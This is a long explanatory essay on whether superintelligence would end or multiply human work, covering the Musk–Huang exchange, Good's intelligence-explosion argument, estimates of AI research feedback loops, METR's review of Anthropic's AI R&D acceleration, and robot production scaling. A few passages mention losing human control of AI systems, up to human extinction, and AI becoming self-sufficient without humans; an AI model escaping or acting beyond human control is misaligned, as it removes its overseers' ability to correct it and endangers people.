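# Would superintelligence end human work or multiply it?

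## The two forecasts and what separates them

Most forecasts of how superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) would affect human work take one of two views. The end-of-work view is that superintelligence would soon make human labour unnecessary. The more-work view is that advanced AI would bring a long period in which people have more to do than before, at a faster pace, because people have to build the robots and hardware, check the results and adapt institutions to them.

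Elon Musk and Jensen Huang shared a stage at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025 and disagreed about how robots and AI would affect the workforce in the long term. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*, Musk, chief executive of the car and robot maker Tesla, predicted that in 10 to 20 years "work will be optional". He compared having a job to growing vegetables, which is much harder than buying them at the shop but which some people do anyway because they enjoy it. Coacci (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says AI will actually make everyone a lot busier*, quotes the guess by Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would make both men busier because they have so many ideas they have not yet got round to.

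The full exchange contains less disagreement than the headlines did. In the informal transcript that Shimabukuro (2025) took from a video of the event, Musk adds that there is "a lot of work to get to that point" and that no useful humanoid robot exists yet. Huang notes that one could look at different time horizons, applies his claim about busier people only to the near term, and ends by joking that Musk should let him know right before money stops mattering. So Huang offered no forecast for 2040, and Musk's forecast for 2028 is roughly the same as Huang's.

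Huang has since repeated the near-term half of his forecast. In July 2026 he said that AI automates tasks without necessarily eliminating jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*). By September he was saying that AI would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, some of them in the skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). That is a small number compared with the more than 150 million people employed in the United States alone. Neither man is neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips and Musk wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from its Optimus robots, which have had continuous production delays (Fortune, 2026). Their remarks are useful statements of the two positions but very weak evidence for either.

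### The last invention

A much older and better argument for the end-of-work view comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded, in a line people still quote, that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

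Good had considered the effect on jobs a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined medicine making giant strides every month while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". The essay lists unemployment among the problems the machines would create, because they would design efficient low-grade robots. Good gave 1978 as the date for all this, but warned that his guess might be wrong. The 1965 paper mentions the possibility that the human race becomes redundant in part of one sentence, alongside the question of whether a machine could feel pain.

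Good's argument has two gaps. First, machines that can design better machines set off an explosion only if their ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow but gives no reason to think this condition holds. Second, an invention is a design, which still leaves the digging, building, installing and repairing, so people could make their last invention and still have a lot of work to do.

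### What the terms mean

Later writers distinguish two levels of AI where Good described one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at about human level. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The thresholds vary by author. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It says a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

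Genewein and colleagues also considered and rejected a definition more directly relevant to work. Under that definition, a machine is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to what it can do. One of their objections is that readers would infer that humans are obsolete, when humans are still needed to use the machine to produce things that humans find worthwhile. That is true, but it leaves open whether wanting things and asking for them amounts to a job.

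An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, which compresses years of advances into months or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can use a better program for research almost immediately, while better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. The term refers only to progress in AI, not to any resulting changes in places such as farms or hospitals.

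Full automation means that machines can do every task, including physical ones, whether or not people use them for all of those tasks. For example, a robot that cuts hair well does not put a barber out of business if customers still prefer the barber.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. In an economy with an income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers as a group receive 60. If income grows tenfold to 1,000 while the labour share falls to 20%, they receive 200, more than three times as much as before.

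Finally, idleness means having no work that anyone needs done. It differs from chosen leisure and from unemployment, which brings a loss of income. A person can have no necessary work and still live comfortably, which is the condition Musk was describing.

### Four questions in one dispute

"Will superintelligence end work?" bundles together several questions that have different kinds of evidence behind them:

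1. Does automated AI research accelerate itself?
2. Does the physical economy follow quickly?
3. Does anyone still need human labour?
4. Do people without necessary work become idle?

Good's argument concerns only whether research accelerates itself. In the modern version, AI systems work as researchers and produce better AI systems, which then join the research workforce. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, and conclude that this loop could radically accelerate progress. If research does accelerate itself, many forecast dates would move earlier, but we could conclude almost nothing from that about employment outside the AI companies, because most of the economy is not AI research.

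People who agree about the software disagree about how fast the physical economy would follow. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for the explosion, but grant that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve things. Musk similarly said on stage that electricity and mass would remain as constraints after money had ceased to matter. By contrast, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

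Even if the robots do arrive, people may still be needed. Capability and need are separate, as with the barber, and even Binder expects that people may want humans to keep doing jobs like babysitting and singing. The end-of-work view requires the remaining work to be too little to matter. When Fortune asked about Musk's forecast, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that if labour is "just not very useful anymore", people will have to rethink how they structure society.

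John Maynard Keynes raised the question of idleness in 1930, when he forecast a future of short working hours. Musk's gardener has plenty to do without any necessary work, so the end of work need not mean idleness. Whether most people would take up gardening is an empirical question, though, and it is doubtful that they would. Korinek told Fortune that people draw satisfaction from relationships, most of which now come from work. Musk himself has questioned whether life has meaning if machines do everything better. People who lose necessary work would also need another source of income, or they would simply be unemployed. Musk has suggested a "universal high income" without explaining how it would work, and the labour economist Samuel Solomon told Fortune that finding the political will for a basic income is a separate problem from establishing the need for one.

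The two views have different burdens of proof. The end-of-work view is right only if machines can do nearly everything, they are built out quickly, and hardly any demand for people remains. If any of these conditions fails, people keep working, but that alone does not give them more work. Work grows only if new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over the old ones, so anyone who holds the more-work view has to explain where those new tasks would come from.

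### How the answers combine

Because the questions are separate, so are the answers, and some of the mixed outcomes are at least as plausible as the pure ones.

An intelligence explosion could be followed by a great deal of human work. Suppose AI research accelerates itself, and within a year the resulting system can design a vaccine against any known virus in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues observe that vaccines, unlike viruses, do not spread by themselves, so somebody has to manufacture them, distribute them and administer them to one recipient at a time. Unless capable robots are also available in large numbers, people will have to do this work, and there will be far more vaccines to give. The same would largely be true of new batteries or bridges.

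Human work could also gradually disappear over a generation without an intelligence explosion. In what Genewein and colleagues call Cognitive Industrialization, today's AI abilities merely get cheaper. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing now would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems never learned to do anything new. An insurer, for example, could automate one more type of claim each year and not replace the clerks who retire, until it had no clerks left by 2050. This example covers only work that AI can already do, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that many cognitive tasks might still require humans, who would then become the bottleneck.

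The economist Ioana Marinescu extends the gradual view to physical work. She told Fortune that she agrees with Musk that full-scale automation is the future of labour but doubts his timeline. Robots remain expensive and highly specialised, and further progress on machines tends to get harder after two centuries of building them. If she is right, Musk is wrong only about the timing, which is a different mistake from the one Huang's reply suggests.

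Binder's calculation assumes AGI at a competitive cost, but no other new technology and no AI that improves itself into superintelligence. Physical production still takes off, though overall production would need several years to double. Meanwhile, investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. Binder forecasts the end of most industrial labour, but thinks it plausible that factory employment would first rise during the boom.

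That makes the length of the busy period a large part of the disagreement. Both sides, including Musk and Binder, expect some extra work in the early years. For the more-work view to hold, the period has to last decades, long enough for a person to train for an occupation, practise it and retire from it. A five-year construction boom that ends with robots building robots would support the end-of-work view, however busy it was. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 years is near the line between the two views. A supporter of the more-work view could accept the upper end, two decades of "a lot of work", with only minor objections to what he expects afterwards.

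Both forecasts assume, usually without saying so, that people survive and remain in control of AI, although Good made this a condition of his claim about the last invention. Many researchers doubt that the assumption will hold, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. With Chan and colleagues, they warn that an intelligence explosion could severely increase the risk of losing control over AI systems, with human extinction as the extreme case.

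## Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up

I. J. Good never showed that machines could find improvements faster than the improvements became harder to find. Economists have since expressed that comparison as a number that researchers can estimate, and AI companies have started to release data on how much their systems speed up their own research. The estimates lean slightly towards acceleration, and the best data come from an assessment whose most important evidence is not public.

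### How the loop works

AI companies can improve their systems with more and better chips or with better software, which here means the algorithms, code and training data that turn computing power into ability. The loop runs through software and has four steps:

1. An AI system becomes good enough to do research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and checking results.
2. The company runs many copies of it, which enlarges the research workforce.
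3. The larger workforce finds software improvements sooner.
4. The improvements make the next system cheaper to run, so that the same chips can run more copies, or more capable, so that each copy can do more. Either way the workforce grows again.

Older technologies had similar feedback loops. Better chips, for instance, ran better tools for designing chips, but those tools did only part of the design work. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it takes over a growing share of the research, so each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

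The automated workforce could number in the millions, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI matches expert researchers, which today's systems do not yet do, and that it costs no more to run than those systems.

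Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Code is only part of research, so a better measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. By Anthropic's count, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### When the loop accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on the returns to research effort (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software efficiency (A) is the amount of useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

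Suppose AI does all the research. The workforce then grows in proportion to A, the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose also that twice as many researchers achieve twice as much.

If r = 1.5, doubling A means multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, so each doubling needs 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers do that work, so each doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 79%, as long as the last.

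With r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. In general, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). The exponent is positive when r is above 1, so growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
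|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, so a modest difference in r determines whether that gain comes within five years or takes a generation.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, which would mean that the loop slows down.

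Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate how fast a fully automated research process would accelerate. They start from evidence that software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. By their figures, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

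The calculation's averaged figures imply that doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, which seems too generous. It would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Growth economists normally assume the opposite, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubles the speed of progress, and r keeps the same average value, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This difference matters far less than whether r is really above 1.

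The estimates may be too low or too high. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been important in recent years. They also treat a more capable system as a larger number of researchers, although many mediocre researchers may never equal one brilliant one. On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill measured the research workforce by counting the people who had published papers in a field, and a field's boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Economists have also tested these equations only on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether the equations still work at the speeds in the table.

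### Experiments need chips

Testing a new training method takes computing power, which an automated workforce cannot create by thinking harder. A test on a small model may reveal little about what works in a very large one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion.

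It is unknown whether experiments have to grow like this. Companies already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and an automated workforce might get better at such predictions. It might also favour methods that need fewer experiments.

Chips also complicate the estimates of r. Research workforces and computing power grew together in the past, so crediting researchers with all the progress overestimates what they could do with a fixed supply of chips. If researchers and computing power deserve equal credit and grew at the same rate, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall by half, to between 0.6 and 0.95, and the loop would slow down in all three subfields. Equal credit is only a guess, but this problem is a bigger threat to the case for an explosion than the width of the intervals.

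### Tasks that AI cannot do

The tenfold speed-up calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from partial automation instead. In the standard equations, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

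Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so more of one makes up only poorly for less of another. (The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 0.61 in the model.)

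With that elasticity, AI that could perform half of the tasks would raise total research to at most six times what the human researchers could do alone, however many copies ran, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could perform nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Capability without efficiency also fails, because the same chips are spread over more and more tasks, with less computing power for each.

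So an explosion needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, and each has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the uncertain ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. It occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could resolve much of the dispute.

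The model behind the 49% covers only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, which would lower the figure. It also counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, however gentle. At an r of 1.07, with effort counting one for one, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last. Software would have to become roughly two quadrillion times more efficient before progress ran ten times as fast as at the start, and it would very likely reach a physical limit long before that. Some of the explosions in the 49% would therefore look like steady progress to anyone living through them.

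Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, get a more favourable answer by including research on hardware as well as software. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, fast enough automation of both could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The outcome depends on how quickly the list of human tasks shrinks, and the list need never reach zero, so one hard task need not stop everything. But the result only concerns what is possible, and nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the rest. Including hardware also makes the loop depend on factories, which take years to build.

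### Training runs take months

The largest training runs for new AI models can last three months or more, and a bigger workforce does not obviously shorten them.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that most models of the loop neglect this delay. In the equations behind r, any r above 1 makes A rise to infinity by a definite date, because the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time, the time taken to go once around the loop, also shrinks towards zero.

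If each generation of AI takes a fixed three months to develop, a company gets four generations a year. If each were ten times as efficient as the one before, software would improve 10,000-fold every year, which is exponential growth. If the gain per generation also increased, growth would be faster than exponential, but A would remain finite at every date. Ord is unsure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and for human work it hardly matters whether growth is infinite or just very fast. Four generations a year, each a large advance on the last, would still fit years of progress into months, which is what people ordinarily mean by an intelligence explosion.

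Companies can get around the delay by continuing to improve a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient methods that let a shorter training run reach the same level of ability. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The equations need data that only the AI companies have, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see some of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

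METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

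Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports that other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When the analysis includes other developers' models, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

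Anthropic's public models would not show all of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that the public models alone are also consistent with progress having jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this. The result also surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

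A faster pace is evidence for the loop only if AI caused it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Changes in technique are an obvious candidate, since a new technique can raise the pace without any feedback loop. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up relative to their trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

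The case for the 80% is largely secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial reason, and the existence of such information is weak evidence that the company has found something valuable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to estimate r.

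The benchmarks are also limited, because they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers and Anthropic's models already solve so many of them that further gains hardly show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at AI doubling the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

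### What it takes to double the pace

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

Progress comes partly from additional chips, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software improvements need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers who work four times as fast only double the pace of software progress, and researchers who work nine times as fast triple it. The easy improvements also run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a speed-up of around tenfold for the researchers, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about twelvefold.

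Data on code output suggest a lower figure, at least for the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated that if the code were as good as before, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. This leaves out any help with the rest of the job, so the true figure could be higher.

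Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also supports a more sceptical conclusion. If making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, extra labour has a weak effect, and the next doubling will take another large multiple of it. The loop sustains itself only if the faster pace delivers that multiple before the easy improvements run out. Whether it does depends on r, which can't be determined from one year of acceleration at one company.

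### Where the agents still fail

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), says the company's agents now complete, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours.

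The agents' success rate varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These failures matter because more efficient inference lets the same chips run more automated researchers, and Tadepalli identifies this efficiency as the likely constraint.

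These are OpenAI's own numbers about a product it sells, and a success rate on tasks that last an afternoon is weak evidence of how well AI would choose a research direction for the next six months. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Its staff still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

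Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. That seems fair. AI is speeding up AI research, and on present evidence the process is about as likely as not to sustain itself without more chips and people.

### What a faster loop would do to human work

Automation has so far left people at the AI companies busy. OpenAI's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments than they did a year ago. Tadepalli's model gives a reason to expect this as long as some tasks still need people. In the model, researchers move to those tasks, and each hour they spend there allows a much larger amount of machine work to go ahead. This fits the more-work view, but it applies to only a few thousand unusually skilled people and lasts only until AI can do the remaining tasks too.

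For people outside AI research, this feedback loop mainly changes when AI could do their jobs. Suppose AI needs 20 more years of progress at today's pace before it can do all of an accountant's job. If progress soon became ten times as fast and stayed that way, two years would be enough. An accountant who is 40 now would then have to find another occupation at 42, instead of being able to work almost until retirement.

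Even if the loop is weak, the accountant's job would not be safe for very long. The r in these models describes software with a fixed stock of chips, but the companies keep buying more chips. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and since 2024 that length has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues note that if the trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would manage projects that take a person several months. The extrapolation is tentative, but it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Someone can consistently believe that r is below 1 and that most office work will be open to automation within a couple of decades.

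A fast loop would also affect some occupations much sooner than others. In programming and mathematics, a model can check its answer and learn from the result almost immediately. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology might depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. Twenty million automated researchers could become excellent programmers well before they could tell whether a new drug was safe, because testing safety requires giving the drug to patients and waiting.

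## How quickly robots, factories and hardware could follow

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long advanced AI would depend on humans. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died, which would require it to run everything from quartz mines to chip plants. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of that at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

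Producing robots, factories and hardware quickly would take an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines and the growth of physical production rapidly accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's economic models, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages:

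1. AI-directed human labour: AI systems tell people what to do with their hands.
2. Autonomous robot factories: robots and other machines replace those people and build more robots.
3. Nanotechnology: extremely small machines build things faster than large ones can.

Forethought expects the expansion of robots, factories and hardware to start later and run more slowly than the intelligence explosion, since even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

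### AI directs, people build

AI-directed labour needs hardly any new hardware. A worker wears a camera, a microphone and an earpiece, and an AI system watches the job and gives instructions. It can also use the recordings to reorganise a whole factory or coordinate thousands of people on one project.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average one, and AI could bring everyone close to their level. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. A further doubling would come from office workers who move into manual jobs. (Two times three times two is 12, which Forethought rounds down.)

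Forethought's account ends with robots copying themselves, but an intelligence explosion and then a great deal of human physical work come first. Forethought expects many people to do manual jobs at this stage because nobody needs their cognitive labour any more. The accountant who loses an occupation at 42 might install solar panels, following instructions from an earpiece. There would be plenty of work, but not for the reason Huang gives, which is that people will be busy because they have so many ideas.

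The tenfold figure could be wrong in either direction. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* passes on David Manheim's objection that the estimate is much too low if the best workers are many times better than the average. The figure could also be too high, because workers need equipment as well as advice. US construction workers work about 40 hours a week, according to the statistics used in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), so extra shifts could get about four times as much use out of the same cranes. But power plants already run for about 140 of the week's 168 hours, so better advice could not get ten times the electricity out of them. A tenfold rise in output would therefore need years of construction first, which would itself employ many people.

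People might also refuse to take directions from AI, and Lee hopes they would. But he thinks AI could in theory run a society by directing willing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He suggests this would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, somebody has to be there. That is still only around one in a hundred of the world's workers, so AI could depend on people for physical work for decades without giving most people a job.

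### Robots that build robots

People can only work so fast, however good their instructions, and once they reach that limit, it becomes profitable to replace them with machines. The factories can replicate themselves once a set of them, staffed by machines, can produce every part of another set, even if no single robot can copy itself.

Forethought makes two estimates of how long the first doublings would take. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they put all that value into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and Forethought thinks superhuman management would cut this to a year or less. The second estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year, because it works day and night and twice as fast as an average person. It would pay for itself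 in five months. After adding the cost of new factories to make the robots and allowing for savings from cheap AI labour, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year.

Binder gets a similar answer from much more detailed data. The US government's tables record what each of 398 industries uses of every other industry's products. Binder replaces wages with the cost of robots and data centres, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and solves for the growth rate g in

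x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of every industry, Ax is the part used up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Suppose there were only one industry, which used 40% of its output for inputs and replacing worn-out equipment, and needed $1 of equipment for every $1 of yearly output. The other 60% would go into new equipment, so g would be 60% a year and output would double in about 14 months.

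Using the real tables, and assuming delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, Binder calculates a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. The doubling time rises to 14–26 months under one common assumption about how much of the output people would consume.

These are maximum speeds for an economy that already has robots for every job. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but don't help much in judging how likely it is. That seems right, and the likelihood depends a lot on how good the robots are.

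### The robots of 2026

Factories already have a lot of robots, but the number grows slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the stock doubles every eight years. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder points out, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could not see or think.

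The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from almost nothing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, while Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry body's claim that China alone shipped over 40,000. That would be most of the 50,000 that Morgan Stanley expected China to ship in all of 2026, according to a report from the start of July (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

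Shipment figures don't measure how much useful work robots do. In April, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could not do much useful work, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The Chinese industry body claims that its members have since moved from small trials to routine deployment. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), a China Economic Net article about the same shipment figure, describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. The article's more modest description is probably closer to the truth, because an industry body has an incentive to call a trial a deployment.

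Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make the existing machines useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are ready. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Robots also have to be durable. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, better software won't make it worth buying.

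Lee's evidence is a fleet of simple wheeled robots that deliver lunch. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years ago, but they still aren't widespread. He suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin margins held them back. One example can't establish a failure rate, and a lunch-delivery robot earns much less than a machine that could do any manual job. Still, it is a useful warning that a working prototype can take a long time to become a common product.

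Price looks like a smaller obstacle. China's Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But the payback time depends heavily on how well the robot works. A $100,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does $30,000 worth of work a year, so it takes more than three years to pay for itself, even if it never breaks down.

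### From 50,000 robots to one per worker

Suppose the world has 3.5 billion workers and 50,000 humanoid robots today and, very generously, that each robot could do an ordinary manual job. Reaching one robot per worker would require 70,000 times as many robots, or about 16 doublings. Starting from 5 million capable robots, as many as there are industrial robots now, it would take between nine and ten doublings.

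| The stock doubles every | Years from 50,000 robots | Years from 5 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 | 19 |
| 1 year | 16 | 9.5 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2.4 |

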